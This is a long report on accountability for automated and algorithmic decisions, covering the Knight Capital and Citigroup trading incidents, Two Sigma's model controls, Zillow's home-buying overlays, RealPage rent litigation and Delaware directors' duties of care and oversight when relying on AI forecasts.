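Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, so staff had to know them already. It gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, which made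 it hard to tell where the new ones came from.

Knight left its technology staff to find the problem while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made matters worse, because those servers still contained Power Peg and began running it too.

These 45 minutes fit Coeckelbergh's claim that people lose control of fast, complex financial technology. Knight's staff could have disconnected the router, but they didn't know what was wrong and had no procedure for when to disconnect it before they found out. The hour and a half before the market opened fits his claim less well, since they had a warning and time to act on it. The software was ordinary code, and engineers could have read every line of it, so the case shows the danger of speed and poor testing rather than of models that nobody can understand.

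The trading that caused Knight's loss also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

### What the chief executive signed

When it announced the settlement, the SEC (2013) called it the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule. This rule, numbered 15c3-5 and adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. They must have controls that work before an order leaves the firm:

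- A capital or credit limit must block orders that would take the firm or a customer over a total set in advance.
- Checks on individual orders must block those with an unreasonable price or size, and those that appear to be duplicates.

The firm must also keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

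Knight checked orders before they reached the router but had no adequate check on the orders it sent out. Comparing the two would have exposed the fault almost at once. Knight's compliance staff had missed this gap because their review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but according to the SEC, it did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

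In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate, which stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. It should have stated that the firm's controls did comply. The SEC treated this as a violation, although it accepted that the wording was a drafting error the chief executive hadn't noticed. Eight senior employees had signed similarly worded statements in a report to the chief executive.

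Better wording probably wouldn't have changed anything, because all nine believed that Knight complied. Certification is a form of process accountability, and its value depends on the process behind it. A chief executive who must sign has a reason to ask how the firm might fail, but she can't learn that from a list of existing controls.

The SEC censured Knight, fined it $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The fine was less than 3 per cent of what Knight had already lost, so it cannot have given the firm much more reason to be careful. It may have mattered more to other brokers, who could now see what the SEC expected of them.

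### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading company made a typing error that briefly created an order to sell $444 billion of shares. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the events almost minute by minute. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also covers the history of the firm's controls. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

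On a bank holiday in Britain, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. A tool for calculating how much of each share to sell was unavailable, so the trader chose a ready-made European index in the order system. The trader then typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units, each worth more than $7,600, instead of the box for their value in dollars.

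The trader then looked at a field that normally shows the order's value, calculated as the quantity times the index price. Because a data feed was down, the software used a price of −1, so the field showed −58 million, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard limits, which a trader can't override, but most concerned soft limits. The trader could either override all the soft warnings or cancel the whole order. Reading the list at one warning per second would have taken nearly 12 minutes, but the first orders had gone out by 8:56:40.

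One of the soft limits applied to the value of the whole order and was set at $100 million. The order was more than 4,000 times that amount. But the data feed was down, so the warning showed only that the value could not be found, and it appeared at the bottom of the list.

The trader overrode the soft warnings. A second window then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The poor design of the first window can't fully explain this, because the second showed the correct total. This seems to be automation bias. Habit may also have contributed, since a trader had explained after a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020 that warnings appeared often because of problems with prices and market data.

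Other controls then stopped much of what was left.

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading algorithm's system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never blocked or suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order. The controls had blocked or suspended about 94 per cent of the original value, but Citigroup sold 24 times what the trader had intended.

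The people who were supposed to monitor the algorithm didn't stop it. The usual team was on leave and had handed over to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, all visibly linked to one trader, but didn't pass them on. Its staff were phoning other desks and reading the newswires to find out why European markets were falling. Another team's monitoring system filtered out most of the alerts. That team emailed the desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

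The trader found the mistake at 9:07, while checking a colleague's work in a separate risk system. The system showed that the desk had sold far more than it had bought, and that the gap was growing. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, after several attempts. An index of European shares had fallen just over 4 per cent from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

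### Four years of warnings

According to the Financial Conduct Authority, a hard limit on the value of the whole order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a limit since May 2013. The London desk got one 11 days after the incident, which suggests that the nine-year delay was not caused by any major technical difficulty.

The Prudential Regulation Authority lists many earlier signs that the firm's controls were weak. Three of them show how differently a limit can fail:

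- In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft limits. They warned that mistaken orders might disrupt the market.
- Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed the maximum trade value in a price-quoting system about 985 times without the approval they needed. They didn't know that they needed it.
- In January 2021 a software change accidentally switched off a check for duplicate orders. In May the system produced more than a million orders for one company's shares, at about 600 a second, and the exchange noticed before Citigroup did.

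Although Citigroup had fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had found, the August 2020 report came close to describing what would happen 21 months later. Also in August 2020, the PRA wrote to regulated firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. However, any large bank has a long list of audit findings, and it is easy to pick out the important ones after an accident.

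It is hard to call the incident a responsibility gap, because managers knew about the weakness and could have corrected it. They therefore met both of Aristotle's conditions for responsibility. The harder problem is the older "problem of many hands". The notices describe failures by desks, control teams and "equities management", but an outsider can't tell from them which manager should have introduced the New York limit in London.

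The PRA fined the firm £33,880,000 and the Financial Conduct Authority fined it £27,766,200. Both regulators reduced their fines by 30 per cent because the firm settled early. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### Choosing limits in advance

The PRA's algorithmic trading rules require firms to have effective controls that suit their business. Firms must set trading limits, prevent mistaken orders, avoid contributing to a disorderly market, and fully test and properly monitor their systems. The Financial Conduct Authority has a similar rule. Both come from EU law, which sets out the controls in more detail in a technical standard, RTS 6. It requires firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. Firms must also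 be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately (a "kill switch") and must assess their own compliance every year.

A kill switch works only if somebody decides to use it, and even a short delay can be expensive. Knight built up unwanted positions at an average of nearly $150 million a minute, and Citigroup sold about $100 million of shares a minute. At those rates, a manager who noticed at once but spent five minutes phoning colleagues would have let through another $500 million to $740 million in trades. An automatic limit would have stopped the orders at a preset amount, however long the manager took.

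Executives therefore have to decide in advance how large the limits should be, who may change them, and when staff should stop a system before they know what is wrong. At Knight, an instruction to disconnect any router whose output didn't match its incoming orders would have helped more than engineering skill.

Setting a limit involves a trade-off, as ordering inventory does. A low limit blocks legitimate trades and traders will press to raise it, while a high one lets expensive mistakes through. Citigroup's hard limit for each company's shares within an order had been $2 billion, and the firm cut it to $250 million after the incident. The new limit for a whole order, $4 billion, is nearly 70 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell. An extra zero would make that order $580 million, still well below the whole-order limit.

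Limits also become outdated. Citigroup's algorithm suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent. That was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it until after the incident two years later. At 5 per cent, the control would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. If the higher threshold had had an expiry date, someone would have had to reconsider it.

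Soft limits, which a trader can override, have some value because a trader, like a demand planner, sometimes has information the software lacks. But a trader who can override hundreds of warnings with one click doesn't need a reason to override any of them. Citigroup could have required the trader to retype the order's total value or get a colleague's approval before overriding a limit. Either step would slow ordinary trading slightly, so firms would have to reserve it for very large orders.

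These enforcement records do not show how often trading systems get out of control. When a hard limit blocks a mistaken order, the trader corrects it and no regulator publishes a notice. The same typing error in New York would not have appeared in any public record. To estimate how often limits work, researchers would need firms' logs of blocked orders and records of mistakes that got through but were too small to attract attention.

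### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

Order limits offer little protection when someone changes the model that decides what to trade. Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, uses computer models to choose investments for its clients. In January 2025 the SEC found that employees had recognised by March 2019 that weak access controls left some models vulnerable to changes that could reduce clients' returns. The firm did not fix the problem until August 2023.

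One employee at Two Sigma made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments for its clients that it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

This failure was in some ways harder to detect than Knight's. A trade based on an altered model can have a normal size and price and so stay within every limit. Poor returns don't reveal the change either, because a sound model may also lose money for months. The firm has to control the model itself by restricting who can change it, requiring a second person to approve each change, and regularly comparing the version in use with the approved one. Checks of this kind would also have found Knight's missing code.

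The case led to charges against an employee. In a separate complaint, the SEC alleges that he obtained millions of dollars in incentive pay through fraud. Prosecutors announced criminal charges on 11 September 2025, when he was a fugitive. The indictment accuses him of secretly manipulating the models, according to *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. These are allegations rather than findings.

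A case against one person for deceiving an employer is easier to bring than a case against several managers for leaving a known weakness in place for four years. The SEC penalised the firm for that weakness, as it had in the Knight case.

In the Knight and Citigroup orders, regulators fined the companies, not the technician who missed a server or the trader who typed in the wrong box. They treated these mistakes as ones that a well-run firm should expect and guard against. From Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, one would expect regulators to punish the employees. The two may still have faced other consequences, such as dismissal or a cut bonus, which a regulator's order against a company would not necessarily show.

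## Court records on algorithmic home-buying and rent-setting

The American property company Zillow bought thousands of houses over several months and paid too much for many of them. Zillow blamed its forecasts, while its investors blamed executives, who they said had overruled the forecasts. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, has faced lawsuits from tenants, states and the US Justice Department. Neither dispute has gone to trial, so much of the record consists of allegations that no court has tested.

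### How Zillow priced the houses it bought

In 2018 Zillow, which had until then run property websites, started Zillow Offers, which bought, repaired and resold houses. The investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) describes how Zillow decided what to offer. A model called the Zestimate estimated a house's value. If the owner asked for an offer, a pricing expert adjusted that estimate, and other models forecast how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow used the results to make an initial offer, then inspected the house and subtracted repair costs to reach a final one.

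The company wanted to earn from fees and services rather than from large gains on resale. It aimed for a return on each house, before interest, of between −2 and +2 per cent. On a $350,000 house, that is a gain or loss of at most $7,000, which leaves little room for forecasting error.

On 25 February 2021, Zillow announced that the Zestimate would become its initial offer in some markets. In *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington described this change as removing the pricing expert from the initial offer and making Zillow rely even more on its algorithms. An inspection still preceded the final offer.

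Zillow's chief analytics officer defended the model's accuracy on television that day. He said that when owners turned down an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from the offer by less than 1 per cent. This comparison leaves out the houses Zillow bought. Suppose a model overvalues half of a group of houses by $20,000 and undervalues the other half by the same amount. Its average error is zero, but owners who know their houses well are more likely to accept the high offers, so the company buys more of the overvalued houses.

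### Project Ketchup

Zillow's first problem in 2021 was that its forecasts underestimated how fast house prices were rising. As a result, the company earned 5.49 per cent per house before interest in the first quarter, well above its 2 per cent ceiling, but its offers were too low to attract enough sellers. It bought 1,856 houses that quarter, fewer than planned, against a long-term target of 5,000 a month. The complaint says that a daily updated dashboard called "Goals Pacing" tracked purchases against the targets, and that a senior vice-president called the shortfall "code red".

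The investors allege that executives responded with "Project Ketchup", a plan to catch up with a rival, Opendoor. Under this plan, Zillow added "overlays" to the prices that its algorithm and analysts had chosen. The 2022 ruling recounts the allegation that between about June and August 2021 these raised offers by an average of 400 to 800 basis points across all markets. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 600 basis points on a $350,000 house come to

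$$0.06 \times \$350{,}000 = \$21{,}000,$$

or three times the $7,000 that Zillow was prepared to lose. Purchases rose to 3,805 in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third.

An overlay of this size wasn't necessarily reckless at the start. Taking 6 points off a return of about 5.5 per cent leaves a loss of about 0.5 per cent, which is within Zillow's range. Taking off 8 points leaves a loss of about 2.5 per cent, which is outside it. Both calculations assume house prices would keep rising as fast as before. The boom had been giving Zillow a margin for forecasting errors, and with the overlays Zillow paid that margin to sellers.

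The overlays also added a different kind of human judgement to the price. A pricing expert might have known that a particular house was on a noisy road, but an overlay applied to every market reflects only a general view of house prices or, if the investors are right, the number of houses the company wanted to buy.

The complaint also alleges that Zillow ordered less renovation work and paid lower rates for it. Contractors began refusing jobs, and unrepaired houses piled up while Zillow paid interest on them.

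On 18 October Zillow said it would stop buying houses for the rest of the year, and blamed a backlog of renovations. On 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers. *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026) reports a write-down of $304 million and the loss of a quarter of the company's jobs. A court order of August 2024, which the Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld, mentions a write-down of as much as $569 million, including further losses Zillow expected that winter. Homeowners who had accepted high offers did well, while employees, shareholders and, if the complaint is right, contractors did badly.

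### Forecasting error or human override

Zillow told investors that it had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes to a level of accuracy" that made the business safe. Its lawyers later argued that it had entered a new business, disclosed the risks and failed, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. On this account, the executives are responsible for relying on a forecast that proved too inaccurate, and they stopped once they knew.

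The investors say the executives overruled the forecast to meet a purchasing target and then misled the market about it. In August 2021 Zillow attributed its growth to better pricing models and strong customer demand, without mentioning the overlays. On the investors' account, particular executives were responsible for the decision, but the algorithm would have taken the blame. This reverses Elish's moral crumple zone, in which an operator takes the blame for a machine.

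Both explanations could be true of the same house. If the model values a house at $350,000, an overlay adds $21,000 and Zillow resells the house for $340,000, Zillow loses $31,000 before repairs and fees. The model's error accounts for $10,000 of that loss and the overlay for the other $21,000. If the house instead sells for $365,000, the model was $15,000 too low, and the overlay added $6,000 more than was needed to correct it. Zillow could do this calculation for every house if it kept the model's original price, the overlay and the resale price.

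The published totals allow only a rough check. According to the 2024 order, which cites the complaint, Zillow admitted overpaying for nearly 18,000 houses. Spread over 18,000 houses, the $569 million write-down comes to about $31,600 each. Zillow was planning to sell about 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. At that price, overlays of 4 to 8 per cent would be $16,000 to $32,000 per house, so the alleged overlays were large enough to account for at least half of the write-down. That doesn't show that they did, because some of the 18,000 purchases may have had no overlay, and the model's own prices may have been too high or too low.

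A trial might not have settled this, because the case concerned what Zillow told investors. A foolish override isn't securities fraud if executives describe it honestly, but lying about an override may be, even if the override was sensible.

### What the courts decided about Zillow

| Stage | What happened | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, May 2022 | Investors set out their case, relying partly on press reports and unnamed former employees | What the investors allege |
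| Motion to dismiss, December 2022 | The judge assumed the allegations were true and let most claims proceed | The claims were plausible enough to pursue |
| Class certification, August 2024 | The judge let people who bought shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021 sue as a group | Their claims had enough in common |
| Appeal, September 2025 | The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision | Zillow had not shown that its statements left the share price unaffected |
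| Supreme Court, 5 October 2026 | The court refused to hear Zillow's appeal | Nothing about who was right |
| Settlement, 28 October 2026 | Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing | Both sides preferred this to a trial |

The claim that overlays added as much as 7 per cent appears in a Wall Street Journal article, the complaint and the 2024 order. These may amount to one piece of evidence, because the complaint quotes the newspaper and the order cites the complaint. The accounts also differ on how the overlays worked, which matters for establishing who made the decision. The newspaper described automatic additions coded into Zillow's system, while the order describes purchasing managers raising the prices.

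The 2022 ruling narrowed the case. The judge dismissed the claim over Zillow's statement that some cost savings were "durable", because the law gives companies some protection for statements about the future. He allowed the claims about the pricing models to continue because they concerned what Zillow was already doing.

On appeal, Zillow argued that news of its manual overlays couldn't have caused its share price to fall, because it had not disclosed their use until 9 and 17 November 2021, after the fall. The Ninth Circuit found it sufficient that Zillow's earlier announcements had revealed how serious its pricing problems were. Zillow's argument assumes that it did use manual overlays, so their existence seems to be less in dispute than their size, their purpose and whether investors should have heard about them sooner.

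The U.S. Supreme Court gave no reasons for turning down the appeal in *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). Beck (2026) reported in *Judge Sets 2027 Trial For Zillow Home-Flipping Investor Suit* that the case was due to go to trial in September 2027. The settlement, which still needs a judge's approval, makes that unlikely. A trial would require executives to answer questions about the overlays in public.

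Insurance should cover about $48 million of the payment. Zillow (2026) put the remaining cost at $165 million in its third-quarter results and reported a net loss of $158 million for the quarter. Zillow's current shareholders bear that cost, and some of them will have bought their shares long after 2021. The investors had also sued three executives personally, including Jeremy Wacksman, who was chief operating officer at the time and is now chief executive. No court has found that any of them did anything wrong.

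### How landlords receive and accept a recommended rent

RealPage's software recommends rents for a landlord's available apartments, usually every day. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024. According to Mealey's *DOJ Files Proposed Judgment In Antitrust Row With Rental Market Software Company* (2025), the department's central allegation is that RealPage ran landlords' nonpublic information through its software to align their prices. This information included how full each building was and the rents tenants had agreed to pay, which can differ from those advertised.

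A property manager could accept a recommended rent, keep the existing one or choose another. The department alleged that RealPage made accepting the easiest option. With automatic acceptance switched on, the software applied any recommended change within set bounds without anyone's approval. A manager who wanted a different rent had to give a reason, which one of RealPage's pricing advisers could challenge.

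Automatic acceptance turns a recommendation into a default, as one-click approval did for the hotel managers that Garcia and colleagues studied. Requiring managers to give reasons for overrides is harder to judge. Forecasting researchers recommend it as a way to learn which overrides help, but the Justice Department alleged that at RealPage's customers it served to discourage overrides. A manager who must justify rejections but not acceptances will tend to accept when she is unsure, especially if the person reading her reasons works for the company that made the recommendation. A landlord that wanted only to learn from its managers' decisions could also ask for reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

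RealPage says that landlords are free to reject its recommendations and often do. But the rejection rate is a poor measure of independence. Suppose a manager would have charged $1,550, the software recommends $1,600 and she settles on $1,590. This is logged as a rejection, even though she moved $40 of the $50 towards the recommendation, a weight of advice of 0.8. To measure the software's influence, a landlord would need to record its managers' own figures before they saw the recommendations, as researchers did in the advice experiments.

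Software may also make managers willing to charge rents that they would hesitate to set themselves. In 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a RealPage executive had told an industry audience that very few property managers would be willing to raise rents by double digits in a month if they did it manually. The executive was promoting a product, and the remark doesn't show what managers would have done. But it is consistent with the delegation experiments, in which people accepted a dishonest result more readily when they didn't have to specify it.

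### Why sharing data could raise rents

A landlord who raises rents loses some tenants to other buildings, which normally keeps rents down. Suppose a building has 100 tenants who each pay $1,500 a month, and a $50 increase would drive four away. The landlord's monthly income would fall from $150,000 to $96 \times \$1{,}550 = \$148{,}800$.

If three of the four moved to empty apartments in a competitor's building, also at $1,500, the competitor would gain $4,500 and the two landlords together would be $3,300 better off. Software that maximised each landlord's income separately would advise against the increase, while software that maximised their combined income would recommend it. The tenants would pay more in the second case even if the landlords had never spoken to each other.

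Software can use a competitor's data to maximise landlords' combined income or to help one landlord undercut the building next door. What it does with the data is the important question for tenants, and it is hard to tell from outside.

### The RealPage settlements

In January 2025 the Justice Department amended its complaint against RealPage to add several large landlords as defendants. The department therefore treated RealPage as responsible for supplying the recommendations and the landlords as responsible for accepting them. Otherwise, the landlords could have blamed RealPage for its advice, and RealPage could have blamed the landlords for following it.

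RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the agreement stops the software from using competitors' sensitive information to set rents and ends practices that aligned prices. RealPage may still train its models on nonpublic data that is at least a year old, and it must accept a court-appointed monitor. A court can enforce these terms, but they don't establish what RealPage did. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that both sides consented without a trial or any decision on the facts, and that the judgment is neither an admission nor evidence against anyone.

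The government defended its deal with RealPage against a group that wanted tougher enforcement, according to *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026). *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a North Carolina judge approved the deal in May 2026. The Justice Department has been settling with landlords separately, and in July it proposed terms for one of them, Willow Bridge, in another *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026).

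Several states are still pursuing claims against RealPage. The company argues that the federal settlement leaves nothing to decide in their cases, which the states dispute (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). North Carolina's attorney general alleges that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas (WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*).

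Tenants brought their own case in Tennessee against RealPage and dozens of landlords. In October 2026 a judge gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) cautioned that this was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing. Without a verdict, other companies still don't know exactly when a court would treat pricing advice as price-fixing.

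### How much tenants may have paid

The best evidence on rents comes from economists, not from the lawsuits. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim identified which property managers had adopted pricing software and combined this with data on American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. Rents in buildings with the software rose more than others in the same market when demand was strong, and fell more when it was weak. This supports RealPage's defence that its software helps landlords respond to supply and demand. Lowering rents when demand is weak can help both landlords and renters by filling apartments that would otherwise stand empty.

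Calder-Wang and Kim then asked whether landlords using the software were competing with each other. They estimated how tenants choose between buildings, then calculated expected rents under two assumptions: that each landlord maximised its own profit, or that those using the software maximised their joint profit. Actual rents fitted the second assumption better. They estimated that maximising joint profit raised rents by about $25 a month per apartment.

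In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a higher cost to tenants in buildings that used pricing algorithms: $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023, which implies about 4.5 million apartments. The council drew on Calder-Wang and Kim's work, so its estimate isn't independent confirmation of theirs. Their estimate was $300 a year and the council's was $840, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the larger figure is right, the tenants' $360 million in settlements is less than a tenth of what they lost in 2023, although settlements also reflect the chance that the tenants would have lost at trial.

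Nobody can observe what rents would have been under competition, so both estimates depend on a model of them. Landlords also chose whether to buy the software. If those who did were already better at finding tenants willing to pay more, some of the increase that looks like coordination may come from good management. Neither estimate implies that RealPage is the main reason American rents are high, since a shortage of housing would raise them with or without software.

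Economists can use the federal settlement to test the two explanations. If landlords benefit from the software mainly because it responds quickly to demand, it should work almost as well without competitors' current private data. If they benefit mainly because it reduces competition, rents in buildings that use it should fall relative to rents in similar buildings that don't, with the largest falls in cities where many landlords relied on it before the settlement.

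## Who must answer under company law and financial supervision

When a company acts on a forecast, it is usually clear in law that the board, or an officer acting for it, made the decision. British financial regulators also keep on file a named manager for the main areas of each firm's business. These people can't avoid explaining a bad decision by blaming the software, because their duties come with their roles. The philosophers' responsibility gap therefore rarely arises in this part of the law. The people responsible may not have to pay, however, because some rules are designed to protect directors from paying for honest mistakes.

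### What directors must do before they decide

Most of America's largest companies are incorporated in Delaware, and its law governs the duties their directors owe them. The state's *General Corporation Law* puts every company under the direction of its board. A board may delegate work to officers or software, but it remains in charge.

Directors owe the company a duty of care. Before deciding, they must inform themselves of the important facts they can reasonably obtain. Courts find a breach only if directors were grossly negligent, which is much worse than making an ordinary mistake. Under the business judgment rule, courts also presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, a judge won't ask whether the decision was wise.

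In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors lost the protection of the business judgment rule. Trans Union's board had approved a sale of the company at $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. The chief executive proposed the price and described the deal in 20 minutes. The directors saw no study of what the company was worth and didn't ask how he had arrived at $55. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent, even though $55 was well above the shares' market price. A board that accepts a model's revenue forecast without asking how it was produced would be making a similar mistake.

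Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 with section 102(b)(7) of the company statute, which lets a company add a charter clause freeing directors from damages for breaching the duty of care. Most large companies have one. The clause doesn't protect a director who was disloyal, acted in bad faith, knowingly broke the law or took an improper personal benefit. Since 2022 companies have been able to extend it to senior officers, but officers can still owe damages when the company sues them or when shareholders sue on its behalf.

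A director who relies carelessly on a forecast may breach her duty without having to pay damages, because shareholders would have to show something worse than carelessness.

### Whether software can be an expert

Section 141(e), as summarised by Independent Sector (2016), gives directors a further defence. It fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers and employees. She is equally protected when she relies in good faith on information from "any other person", if she reasonably believes the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

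Software isn't an officer or an employee, so it would have to count as an "other person" under section 141(e). In Delaware's statutes, "person" covers companies as well as individuals, but nothing suggests it covers a computer program. Section 172, a similar provision reproduced by FindLaw, protects directors who approve dividends. It uses the same phrase, presumably with accountants and valuers in mind. A director who privately asks a chatbot what another company is worth probably can't use section 141(e) to defend relying on the answer.

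The software's supplier could count as a person, but the board would need reason to believe that the supplier was an expert on the right subject. A supplier may be excellent at building forecasting software but know very little about the business whose revenue it is forecasting. A forecast saved in the company's files might also count as one of the company's records, though "records" more naturally means accounts of past events than predictions.

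In practice, most boards rely on a finance director who presents the forecast. They can avoid these problems if that reliance is reasonable. Most firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey didn't claim a deep technical understanding of AI systems they had bought. If directors know that their finance director can't explain a forecast and that nobody else has tested it, they will find it harder to defend their reliance on her.

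The court in *Van Gorkom* said that section 141(e) protects good-faith reliance but not blind reliance. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, a note in an open-access casebook, accepts that directors can't verify every detail. Law professor Pierluigi Matera applies the same distinction to AI in *Algorithmic Oversight*, arguing that a board must periodically reconsider whether it should still rely on a system. Officers can't use section 141(e), because it covers only board members.

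No court appears to have ruled yet on whether directors may rely on an AI forecast under section 141(e), or on when doing so would be unreasonable. Matera, writing about directors' reliance on AI, cites no such decision. Lawyers therefore have to reason from the statute's wording, which predates the technology.

### The duty of oversight

The duty of care applies to directors' decisions, such as whether to buy a company, while the duty of oversight applies to what they fail to notice or act on between decisions. Delaware lawyers call the duty of oversight the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company. It requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system for central risks and to respond to its warnings.

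Shareholders can show a breach by proving either that the board made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that it had one and consciously ignored its reports. In both cases they must prove bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The judge in the original case called this claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win with (Ervine, 2026, *Duty of Oversight*).

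Directors can face claims for failing to oversee a company's major risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell to proceed after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety, the company's most important risk. In 2023 a court held that officers also have a duty of oversight within the areas they run, in a case where shareholders accused McDonald's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. By the same reasoning, an executive in charge of a bank's forecasting systems would have to tell the board about serious faults in them.

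Two cases against Boeing's directors ended very differently. The first followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. The court let it proceed, and it ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind, according to Ervine. The second followed an accident in January 2024, when a panel called a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed that case on 13 August 2026.

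The shareholders were suing on Boeing's behalf without first asking its board to do so. Zurn could allow this only if most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. The shareholders argued that the board's many reports on manufacturing risks were warnings it had ignored, and that its production targets were too high to meet safely.

Nelles, Traps and colleagues report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that Zurn agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." She thought the reports were at most "yellow flags". They described problems managers were already investigating and fixing, which suggested the reporting system was working. A warning also had to be similar enough to the later accident. Boeing had, moreover, reduced or delayed its production targets when conditions changed. Nelles and colleagues work for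 the law firm that defended Boeing and its directors, so they have reason to emphasise what helps boards, but Ervine describes the ruling similarly.

The ruling makes detailed reporting safer for directors. If every report counted as a warning they had ignored, they would have a reason to ask for fewer. But the ruling also means that a board can receive a lot of bad news, respond to only some of it and escape liability even if a disaster follows. British regulators were less forgiving of Citigroup and treated its long list of trading warnings as a weakness in its controls.

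The duty of oversight mainly concerns illegal conduct and threats to safety, so it fits business forecasts poorly. In 2009 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over the bank's losses on subprime mortgages, holding that directors are not personally liable for failing to predict the future or for misjudging business risk. Much the same reasoning applies to a board whose revenue forecast turns out to be wrong. A bank's board faces a greater risk of liability if software meant to detect money laundering misses suspicious payments, because the law requires the bank to look for them.

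### Whether opaque systems weaken the case for deference

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, argue that AI undermines the reason for the business judgment rule. Courts defer to directors, they say, because directors make their own decisions, even bad ones. But boards increasingly use opaque systems that shape or even determine their decisions, and directors can neither understand these systems nor question them usefully. If the system has in effect made the decision, a court has no human judgement to defer to.

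Montagnani and Passador conclude that deference is justified only when a system informs directors' judgement instead of replacing it. Otherwise the rule would protect directors who no longer do their job. They expect courts to demand more evidence that directors understood and supervised the technology, but they don't propose weakening the rule or creating new duties.

In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Matera argues that directors' existing duties are enough. In his view, AI changes how directors prove their good faith but not the standard they must meet. They don't need to understand how a machine-learning model works, but they must know what the company uses it for, who is responsible for it, how the company tests it and how they will hear about problems with it.

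He also describes a kind of warning that directors could easily miss. Suppose a bank's fraud software flags about 1,000 payments every month for a year, while customers' complaints about fraud double. The dashboard looks normal, but the mismatch suggests that the software has stopped catching new kinds of fraud. A court might well find bad faith if directors learned of the mismatch and did nothing, but directors who never heard about it could not have consciously ignored it.

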